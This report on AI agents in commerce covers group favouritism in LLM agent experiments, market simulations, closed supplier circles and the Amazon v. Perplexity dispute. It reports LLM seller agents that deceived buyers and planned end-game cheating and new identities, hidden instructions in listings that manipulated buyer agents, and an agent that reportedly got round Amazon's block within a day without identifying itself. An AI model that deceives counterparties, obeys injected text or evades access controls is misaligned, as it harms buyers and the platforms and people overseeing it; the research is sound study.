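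Shared history mattered more when giving left the agent with less. In that case, the log of shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the group names added 2.25 points and the log another 7.75, so its agents gave almost everything to their own group. Agents also favoured partners they had never dealt with if those partners carried the group's name.

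To find out which information in the log mattered, Chen replaced the log with invented histories and hid the candidates' group names. These are the results for four of the models. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

| What the agent saw in the log | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
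| Everyone shared evenly | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favoured the other | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favoured itself, but this insider had been stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Most agents copied what they had seen, even when that meant favouring the other group. When the choice was between a stingy insider and a generous outsider, the four smallest OpenAI models still preferred the insider, while the other eleven models preferred the outsider. A capable agent might therefore choose an outsider with a good record over a disappointing insider, provided it can see that record.

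GPT-6 Astra's agents favoured their own group after reading a log in which other groups had done so. In the live games, the model had split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but its agents shared evenly from the start and so never saw anyone do otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards insiders.

Chen also showed agents the same two candidates with and without the log, which comes close to comparing known partners with unknown ones. Without the log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of the ten points for themselves. With it, they kept at most 2.8 on all but two of the OpenAI models. Agents were therefore much more generous to partners they had a history with, but they had to be able to recognise them. When both the group names and the candidates' usual handles were hidden, favouritism fell to about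 zero on 14 of the 15 models. A credential that lets an agent recognise a reliable partner could therefore also help it play favourites.

After an agent switched groups, members on 11 of the 15 models gave an established colleague about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. This is a severe form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. Few agents chose to move. Agents on eight models took none of 2,304 free chances to change groups, even when the other group was richer.

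Bad experiences with insiders didn't make agents turn to outsiders either. When two members of an agent's own group robbed it for five rounds while the rest went along, the agent then typically kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. When a single member cheated, agents stopped giving to that member but treated the rest of the group almost as before. A single fraud within a trusted group might therefore do little to make its members deal with outsiders.

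### When teams can see who made each agent

A group label can still disrupt cooperation when an agent loses nothing by favouring its own group. For *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) built teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of openly available models. In one game, a team had to elect a leader with three quarters of the votes. In another, it had to vote members out until only a few remained. The team succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by supporting its own model family.

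In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. In all the experiments, the teams split into factions by model family when agents could see labels showing one another's family, but never when the labels were absent. When the researchers gave agents false labels, the factions followed those labels, so the split didn't depend on any real similarity between the models.

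Teams with visible labels took 30 per cent more rounds on average and generated 55 per cent more text. Their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. A buyer with money at stake might care less about a seller's model family, because cost greatly weakened the label effect in Chen's games.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents but keeping the information in the software that coordinates them, for accountability. Credentials could work similarly. Ordinary software could check who runs the glove wholesaler's agent and give the dental practice's agent only the information it needs, such as whether the wholesaler's agent is allowed to sell at that price.

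Hiding every sign of similarity could make agents less likely to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Telling agents how similar their partner was could lead them to cooperate, though models differed greatly in how they reacted.

### Choosing among strangers

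Agents in those experiments divided points or voted, but they didn't hire anyone. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and asked it to pick one of six partners. The instructions said all six had the same abilities and costs, and their profiles differed only in personality. In 150 trials in July 2026 where the choosing agent had no personality of its own, it picked the conscientious candidate 69 per cent of the time, the open-minded one 22 per cent and the anxious but vigilant one 9 per cent, and never picked the outgoing, agreeable or balanced ones.

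In another 225 trials, the choosing agent also had a personality. It picked a partner with the same personality 11.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice. A better comparison is 20 per cent, the rate expected if these agents had shared the strong preferences of the agents without a personality. Conscientious agents account for most of the difference. They chose a conscientious partner in only 29 per cent of trials and often hired a vigilant or open-minded one instead, to cover what they lacked.

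All the candidates were strangers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would choose a partner it knew over a better stranger. It also used only one small model. But it gives some reason to doubt that agents will form circles simply because they prefer partners similar to themselves. The results suggest a different problem for newcomers, since agents chose who got the work based on a sentence or two in a profile. No agent chose the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials, even though the candidates were supposedly equally able.

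### Are agents too trusting of unknown sellers?

If agents trust strangers too readily, their operators have a good reason to restrict them. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets where 100 agents traded with one another. After 30 simulated days, they copied each market and had one of five models run 20 of the agents for another week.

The ordinary instructions told sellers to be truthful, but 15.4 per cent of the deals those sellers agreed to ended with both sides confirming the sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than promised. When the researchers told the 20 agents to exploit others, the figure rose to 33.4 per cent, and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

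In 137 of the 141 bad deals under ordinary instructions, the buyers had inspected the item before confirming. The inspection only returned a quality value stored with the listing, so it might not have exposed a false description or a missing item. A better inspection would have removed most of the reward for cheating. Instructions to exploit others raised the tested agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. If every inspection had revealed the truth and buyers had refused the bad items, the same instructions would have raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

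Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether sellers could earn strangers' trust by putting money at risk. The buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-4o. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one. In one market, which had only ratings, about 46 of 357 purchases were counterfeit. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on a high-quality claim, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake if it was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 purchases, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled.

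Ratings alone worked badly partly because sellers planned ways around them. When the researchers questioned the sellers, they found that every one intended to cheat near the end of the game, and 63 per cent showed signs of planning to return under a new identity. The stakes worked less well during a simulated price war, when deception was about as common as with ratings alone. Each market ran only five times, so the exact numbers matter less than the large difference between the two markets.

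Models also differ in how easily sellers can manipulate them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulation where businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the businesses that used them. An operator whose model is easily manipulated has more reason to limit it to known sellers.

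An agent may identify a bad partner and still not act on that knowledge. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) covers repeated negotiations in groups with a hidden adversary. The agents identified the adversary within a few games, but without guidance on using that knowledge, they did not get significantly better outcomes. Giving agents a simple rule, such as refusing advance payment to any seller below a certain rating, might help more than giving them another source of information.

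### What gossip can do

Agents can also learn about strangers from others who have dealt with them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where an agent could give something up to help a partner it would never meet again, and the partner gained more than the agent lost. In one version, the partner could then post a public message about how the agent had behaved. Agents on six of the eight models never helped without these messages, but helped between 60 and 100 per cent of the time with them, depending on the model.

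A selfish agent has a reason to help if a good name will bring it enough help later. Suppose help costs *c* and is worth *b* to the partner, and an agent values each round at a fraction *γ* of the one before. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If help costs $1 and is worth $5, *γ* has to be at least 0.2. But everyone refusing to help is also stable, because nobody gains by helping if the others ignore the gossip.

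Cooperation also depends on agents not knowing when the game will end. When they knew how many rounds remained, agents running on reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when they could gossip. A good reputation is worthless after the last round, so a selfish agent refuses to help then. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round. A short-lived agent has the same reason not to help.

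Agents gradually stopped helping a player who never helped anyone. The researchers then added two cheats who praised each other and spread lies about the rest. On most models, honest agents still earned more than the cheats because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But they would have no experience of a newcomer, so false gossip about one might do more damage. Two liars are also an easy test compared with ERC-8004, where most reviewers are probable Sybils. Zhu and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could ostracise some participants unfairly.

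### Choosing partners by their conduct

In the gossip game, agents could refuse to help but couldn't choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) gave people that choice in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*. They recruited 785 participants online and placed them in networks of about 20. In each round, a participant could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 units, or pay nothing and still receive whatever the neighbours gave.

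The researchers compared four kinds of network:

- In fixed networks, participants kept the same neighbours throughout.
- In shuffled networks, a computer assigned new neighbours at random every round.
- In slow networks, the computer picked 10 per cent of all pairs after each round and let one person in each pair cut or form a link.
- In fast networks, it picked 30 per cent of pairs instead.

Before deciding whether to change a link, participants learned what the other person had just done. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed, shuffled and slow networks but stayed high in the fast ones. Participants tended to cut links with people who hadn't cooperated and form links with people who had.

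Knowing one's partners was therefore not enough. Participants in the fixed networks met the same people every round, but they could punish a selfish neighbour only by withholding help from all their neighbours at once. A closed group that nobody can join or leave has some of the same weakness. Its members may cooperate better if they can drop a bad partner and find a replacement, who could come from outside the group.

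Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, ran a similar game with eight agents on four small models. In mixed groups, Mistral agents cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time, and Phi-3 agents at most 37 per cent. When all the agents used the same model, cooperative models tended to build denser networks, while Gemma 3's networks lost links. The study didn't include a fixed network for comparison, so the results don't show whether choosing partners made the agents more cooperative.

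Agents may respond to familiar partners differently from people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while most of the small open models it covers either cooperated a great deal in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents making decisions about risk in pairs took some account of their partners' preferences but, unlike people, showed no detectable tendency to return concessions. If an agent doesn't adjust to how its partner behaves, a long relationship gives the partner less reason to behave well.

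### Helping only one's own group

People in the 2011 experiment could judge others by what they did, but the simulated agents in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) could see only a neighbour's colour. The agents were simple programs on a 50-by-50 grid. Each had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help those of other colours. Helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring settled next to their parents and usually inherited their colour and rules.

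After 2,000 rounds, 76 per cent of agents helped only agents of their own colour, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the four possible combinations of rules had been equally common. The strategy spread because neighbours of the same colour were often relatives with the same rules, so they tended to return the help. Agents that helped everyone also helped neighbours that gave them nothing.

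Agents helped in 74 per cent of their encounters overall, but 88 per cent of their choices fitted the rule of helping only their own colour. These figures imply that agents helped their own colour at least 86 per cent of the time and refused other colours at least 68 per cent of the time.

An average for a whole market could hide a similar divide between circles. Suppose 90 per cent of dealings take place inside circles and 95 per cent of those go well, while only 30 per cent of dealings between circles go well. If the circles then stopped dealing with one another, the overall success rate would rise from 88.5 to 95 per cent, even though fewer dealings would go well. Success inside a circle may also harm outsiders, for instance if sellers who trust one another agree to keep prices high.

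The simulation is weak evidence about how AI agents will behave, because its agents couldn't learn, keep records or move away from their neighbours. Firms copy software settings that work for others, so a rule of dealing only with insiders could spread in a loosely similar way. But a firm can also work out what the rule costs and change it.

### What a closed circle costs

Buyers in a circle have fewer offers to choose from, even if every member is honest. Suppose the value of each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Three offers divide that range into four gaps of equal average size, so the best offer averages 0.75. In general, the best of *n* offers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The table also gives the chance of finding a part that only one supplier in fifty has.

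| Suppliers the agent can reach | Average value of the best offer | Chance that at least one has the rare part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 87% |

For standard goods, the loss is small because offers hardly differ. If the best and worst offers for a case of gloves are only $10 apart, a dental practice that can reach 10 suppliers instead of 100 loses about 81 cents per case. This is less than the $1 it cost to check a stranger in the earlier supply example, so buying gloves inside a circle could easily make sense.

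Offers for a spare part for an old X-ray machine, by contrast, could vary by $5,000 in value to the practice, depending on the price, the part's condition and how long the machine would stand idle. Reaching 10 suppliers instead of 100 would then cost the practice about $405 on average, and reaching only three would cost it $1,200. These figures assume that every supplier has the part. If only one in fifty has it, ten suppliers will probably have none, and the practice may have to replace the whole machine.

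A few members who also deal with other circles can recover much of the loss. Suppose the 100 suppliers form ten circles of ten, and one member of the practice's circle passes on offers from a second circle. The practice can then compare 20 offers, which recovers 53 per cent of the loss in the average value of the best offer. With contacts in three other circles, it can compare 40 offers and recover 82 per cent. Rare parts require more contacts, because even with 40 suppliers the practice has a 45 per cent chance of not finding the part.

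The member who provides the link may want a commission, especially if it also covers losses, as sponsors at the diamond club did. A link to one more circle is worth about 43 cents on a case of gloves but $216 on the X-ray part. Links are therefore more likely to form for unusual purchases, where buyers also need them most.

All these figures assume that the agent compares every offer it can reach. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. An agent that always accepts the first offer gets one worth 0.5 on average, however many suppliers exist, so it loses nothing by staying with a circle of ordinary suppliers.

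More choice made some agents do worse. In one of the simulated markets, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The better newer agents are at comparing offers, the more they stand to lose by dealing only with partners they already know.

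### Who chooses for a deployed agent?

A deployed agent may never face the choices in these experiments. If the practice's allowlist names only three glove suppliers, the agent can't buy from a stranger even if it would prefer to. How many agents end up dealing only with a fixed group of partners will therefore depend mostly on operators' policies, and we can learn little about those policies from games where agents choose freely.

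The games are more relevant when an operator leaves the choice open, for example by telling an agent to buy from any seller with a valid credential. Even then, the operator's wording can change the results considerably. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, shared history stopped affecting GPT-4.1 mini, though it still affected nine stronger models under every wording. In the network game, Fardnia and colleagues found that telling agents to maximise everyone's wealth raised cooperation from 65 to 93 per cent. Changing the model can matter as much. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own group in live games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 shared evenly.

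Chen's agents also weren't acting for anyone who wanted a good price. A purchasing agent with clear instructions to find the cheapest reliable gloves has less room for favouritism than an agent dividing points. A purchasing agent has more room when quality is hard to compare, as with legal advice, because it can then justify almost any choice.

Deployed agents are probably most likely to pick up such habits from past records. An agent that buys supplies every week needs some record of earlier orders. If that record shows a year of network members dealing only with one another, the agent might keep favouring them after the practice has opened its supplier list to others. An operator could test for this by showing its agent the same offer twice, once from a usual supplier and once from an unfamiliar one with equally good credentials. It could also check whether the preference weakens when the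 record describes each supplier's performance but leaves out its network.

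## Who gains market power when agents need admission?

A platform may turn away an agent even if the agent is willing to deal with anyone and can prove who runs it. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unscripted dealing, where agents talk in ordinary language instead of filling in fixed forms, from unrestricted dealing, where any agent may deal with any other. Better language models allow unscripted dealing, but unrestricted dealing depends on the companies that own the agents and the platforms.

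Amazon's Rufus answered questions about products but worked only inside Amazon's store. More general agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, can order from many businesses but mostly do so by clicking through websites made for people. Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who cite Rufus as an example, expect both kinds of agent to give way to agents that deal directly with each other, one acting for the customer and one for the business.

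If any customer's agent could reach any business's agent, people would need platforms like Expedia or OpenTable less, since these are useful partly because they get many businesses to use one format. Such platforms could still vet businesses and settle disputes, but customers could easily switch between them, which would hold down fees. A company with a popular assistant could prevent this by limiting the assistant to businesses on its own platform. When Meta launched free agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram in March 2025, only users of its platforms could reach them.

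### What a walled garden is worth

The owner of a walled garden can remove fraudulent or poor agents, make good ones easier to find and rate, and insure customers against an agent's mistakes. Rothschild and colleagues also expect a few owners to take large profits and hold back competition and new products, as they think app stores do. Businesses would probably pay for better positions in an assistant's rankings. A person might end up with separate assistants for work and home that can't coordinate.

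The earlier supply example gives a rough idea of what the protection is worth. When one stranger in ten was dishonest, the dental practice gained $7.81 per case by checking strangers itself. In a garden with only honest sellers, it would gain the full $10. The practice would therefore pay up to $2.19 per case for the protection, or about 1.2 per cent of the $190 price.

That limit rises as honest sellers move into the garden. Once three quarters of them have left the open market, checking strangers there brings in only $5.34 per case. If the practice has no known supplier to fall back on, it would pay up to $4.66 to buy inside the garden, so the owner could double its fee without improving its service.

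A store with its own agent may prefer to refuse a rival agent rather than charge it for access. Suppose the rival has a million users, earns $2 a month from each, and would lose 400,000 of them if it couldn't shop at the largest store. Its maker would pay up to $800,000 a month to get in. But if 300,000 of those users switched to the store's agent and were each worth an extra $4 a month to the store, refusing the rival would bring in $1.2 million a month, more than the rival's maker would pay.

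If customers have other good stores, few would stop using a rival agent because one store refused it, and that store would lose their orders. A store's power over agents therefore comes mainly from how hard it is to replace, and much less from its ability to check them.

### How Amazon tried to keep Perplexity out

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. The Assistant used the store anyway, without identifying itself as an agent. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes allegations that Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. The companies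 dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the name its agent sent.

In October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop using agents in its store and accused it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

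On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to last while the case continues. She found that Amazon had probably not authorised Perplexity's access to its systems and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

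Judge Chesney relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a website that showed users their contacts from several social networks in one place. The company had kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, put Chesney's order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

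### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Courts had not previously decided whether an agent that helps someone use a website counts as unauthorised access under the CFAA, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Writing for the three judges, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the answer on how Comet works:

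1. The browser runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which sends any further requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The judges took much of this description from a brief by Mozilla, the digital-rights group EFF and others.

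The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation, so the Assistant could not be the party that accessed the store. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers and the Assistant is the user's tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that alone did not mean it had entered too.

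The Power Ventures decision helped Amazon little, because the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it had permission. The CFAA is also mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws in the defendant's favour. Smith noted that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

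### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling that cost Amazon its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent concerns one browser and two statutes. The court found only that Amazon is unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and appeals courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling does by writing that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

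| Matter | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| The Assistant, under the CFAA and the California law | Amazon is unlikely to win, because the user accesses the store |
| New evidence that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely | Left open |
| Other claims against Perplexity, such as torts | Left open |
| Amazon's terms of service | Amazon can still use them to regulate access by its users |
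| Technical blocking by Amazon | No ruling |
| Agents that run on a vendor's servers | No ruling |

Terms of service are a contract between Amazon and its customers. If the dental practice's agent broke them, Amazon could close the practice's account, which would hurt the practice more than the company that made the agent. To sue that company successfully over the breach, Amazon would probably have to show that the company had accepted the terms itself or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

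The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve an outside agent, so Amazon can still try to block one. The judges also didn't decide whether getting around such a block is unauthorised, because they had already found that Perplexity was probably not accessing the store.

The court's reasoning is harder to apply to agents that run on a vendor's servers. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). When Muse opens a page in Amazon's store, one of Meta's computers contacts one of Amazon's, which Perplexity's servers never did. A court could decide that Meta is therefore accessing the store, or it could treat the cloud computer as a tool the user has borrowed. It would have the same reason as before to choose the second view, which is to avoid turning customers into criminals. For now, an agent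 that uses a browser on the user's own computer looks legally safer in the western states.

Other courts could also hold a vendor responsible for what its users do. Before the August ruling, IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cited *Ryanair v. Booking*, which suggests that a company may be liable for directing someone else's unauthorised access. That argument doesn't depend on whose computer sends the request.

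### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent the agent to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

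The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its servers work. If Amazon can show that the servers do more than the judges believed, it may have the new evidence that the judges declined to rule on. Constantin notes that both the new complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

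Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that a service that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. She said food delivery apps have the same obligations towards restaurants. But a restaurant that leaves a delivery app decides only for itself, while Amazon's decision to block Muse also takes Muse's orders away from the many independent sellers in its store. If the glove wholesaler sells through Amazon, Amazon decides which agents can buy from it there, even if the wholesaler wants to serve them all.

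Amazon knew that Meta operated Muse, and Constantin describes the two companies as business partners. Amazon objected to how the agent behaved in its store, so a credential that only named Meta would have added little to what Amazon already knew.

### Security as a reason and as a pretext

Some of Amazon's objections to Muse concern security. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' passwords, and scrapes data from their accounts. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Even if that is true, Amazon has to trust Meta's storage, and a hijacked agent could use a password it can't see.

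Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without using their shopping history. This could make shopping worse for customers, but it could cost Amazon money too. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025 at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. If agents that ignored advertisements did 10 per cent of the shopping on Amazon, and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose $6.8 billion a year.

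Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges didn't rule on Amazon's motives, but they found its evidence of security risks weak. Only one risk in the statement from Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also said it had fixed any problems and that the expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Amazon might still produce better evidence at a trial.

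A platform can have both motives, and it has good reason to mention only the more respectable one. So how its rules work in practice is better evidence of its motives than its stated reasons are.

Published criteria for admitting agents are one thing to look for. A store worried about theft could announce that agents must identify themselves, keep passwords in approved storage and ask customers to confirm payments. It should keep its fraud-detection methods secret, because swindlers would study them, but makers of honest agents need to know what to build. IAPP notes that Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. In a statement, Hendrickson claims that Amazon may also refuse agents that do identify themselves, and gives no conditions under which it would have to admit one.

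It is harder to judge whether a store offers rivals equal terms, because its own agent may be safer. That agent can work inside the store's systems without giving another company the customer's password. Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, began appearing by default in the store's search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Alexa has access and Muse doesn't, but the possible safety difference makes this only modest evidence of self-interest.

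Comparing outside agents with one another would be more informative. If a store admitted 18 of 20 agents from companies that sell neither goods nor advertising, but only 2 of 20 equally secure agents from its competitors, fear of fraud could hardly explain the difference. The test would need agents with similar credentials, password storage and fraud records.

A right of appeal can expose mistakes, provided someone outside the business that gains from the refusal decides the appeal. The appeal also needs a deadline, because a start-up that waits a year for an answer may run out of money. The owner can still keep an agent out during the appeal if there is evidence of theft, but it should at least tell the maker which condition the agent failed.

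The platform should also accept credentials from outside issuers that meet its standards. If it accepts only its own, competitors need its permission even when another issuer has already checked them. The platform can reasonably refuse a careless issuer, but a ban on all outside issuers is hard to justify on security grounds.

Amazon has already refused programs that identify themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to the programs its robots.txt file bars. That program gives its own name, so Amazon can't have barred it for hiding its identity, although the company may have had other reasons, such as protecting its data.

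Muse could provide a better test, since Meta began signing some of its requests in October. Suppose Meta signed all of them, let an outside auditor inspect its password storage and required customers to confirm each purchase. If Amazon still refused Muse, its security objections would look much less convincing. Pattison and colleagues' proportionality test raises the similar question of whether a milder measure would be enough. Amazon could, for example, let outside agents compare products but require the customer to complete the purchase.

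On the public evidence, commercial interest explains the breadth of Amazon's refusals better than security does. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, even though these companies differ in how openly they identify their agents. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be "the front door" to the internet. Amazon's complaints about hidden agents and stored passwords are still reasonable, and a fair admission rule would have to address them.

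### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper too?

Amazon controls one very large store, while Cloudflare helps many websites decide which agents to let in. Critics object that Cloudflare's list of recognised agents makes the company a private gatekeeper, because a site owner who allows only listed agents may turn away others without considering them.

The measurements of refusals give this objection some support, since sites behind Akamai refused an unknown bot far more often than sites behind Cloudflare did. The owners of those sites probably don't differ that much in their attitudes to unknown bots, so much of the gap may come from the two companies' default settings. If so, either company could change a newcomer's access to thousands of sites by changing a default.

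Cloudflare's defenders can reply that nobody needs the company's permission to publish a key or a list of agents. A site owner can import someone else's list, write a separate policy or move to another traffic provider. A seller on Amazon does not have this control over which agents may enter the store.

Site owners can do what that reply says, but most may never do it. Suppose 95 of 100 sites keep the same provider's default list and the other five each choose their own. A newcomer can reach 95 sites by persuading the provider. If the provider rejects it, the newcomer can reach only five sites, even after persuading all five independent owners.

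A provider could make other lists more useful by offering several when an owner sets up a site. It could also publish how many sites use each list and how many change the default. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether owners agree with Cloudflare's choices or have never looked at them.

Unlike Amazon, Cloudflare has no store to protect from rival shopping agents, but it sells a remote browser service that competes with Browserbase. It still included Browserbase among the first four agents on its list of signed agents. This is some evidence against the idea that Cloudflare uses the list to exclude competitors, but we can't infer much from one early decision about how it would treat a strong competitor later.

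Large email services and browser makers have gained similar power over who can reach their users. A bad decision by Cloudflare would be easier for a site owner to override, but it could affect many more sites than a decision by Amazon. Competition between traffic providers would help site owners more than agents, because an agent can't choose which provider a site uses.

### What competition law requires

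US competition law rarely forces a company to deal with a rival. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly, partly by punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere, but that lawsuit doesn't concern outside shopping agents. Although the Perplexity ruling isn't a competition decision, the court found that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and needlessly limit a new technology. Agent makers may repeat that point in other cases.

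In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can set rules for how a powerful technology company treats its users and competitors, but only after designating it for a particular activity. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, but not Amazon's store. In February 2026, Apple offered commitments to the authority on handling developers' requests to use iPhone features. Such features matter to an agent that has to read the screen or work with other apps.

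The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has covered Amazon's marketplace since 2023, goes further. A customer can authorise another company to receive the data from their use of the marketplace, free of charge and in real time. The dental practice could therefore let an outside agent see what it has ordered and suggest cheaper suppliers. But the right to data doesn't include a right to place orders, and the Act doesn't expressly require a marketplace to accept them from another company's agent.

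The Act is stricter about operating systems. Their owners must let other companies use the same features that the owners' own services use. Owners may take security measures only if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified, so an owner that refuses access bears the burden of proof. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for rival AI services on Google's Android.

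The Commission has also used ordinary competition law to challenge the exclusion of AI assistants. Meta's new rules for businesses on WhatsApp shut out other companies' general-purpose assistants, while Meta's own remained available. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that this appeared to break competition law and that it intended to order Meta to restore access during the investigation. Seven months later, Amazon shut Meta's Muse out of its store.

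## Are closed circles of agents easier to oversee?

People who oversee AI agents must be able to find out what the agents did, work out who is responsible and stop the agents if necessary. A closed circle can make this easier for its members, who have agreed to common rules, but harder for everyone else, including regulators.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined the problem for the Australian government in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). The report distinguishes three settings by the rules that bind both parties.

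| Setting | Who makes the rules | Why one agent might trust another | Who can stop a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The same organisation runs both | The organisation |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | The members together, or a platform | Both operators accepted the rules | Its operator, or whoever runs the shared system |
| Open environment | Nobody, for everyone | Only what it can verify | Its operator |

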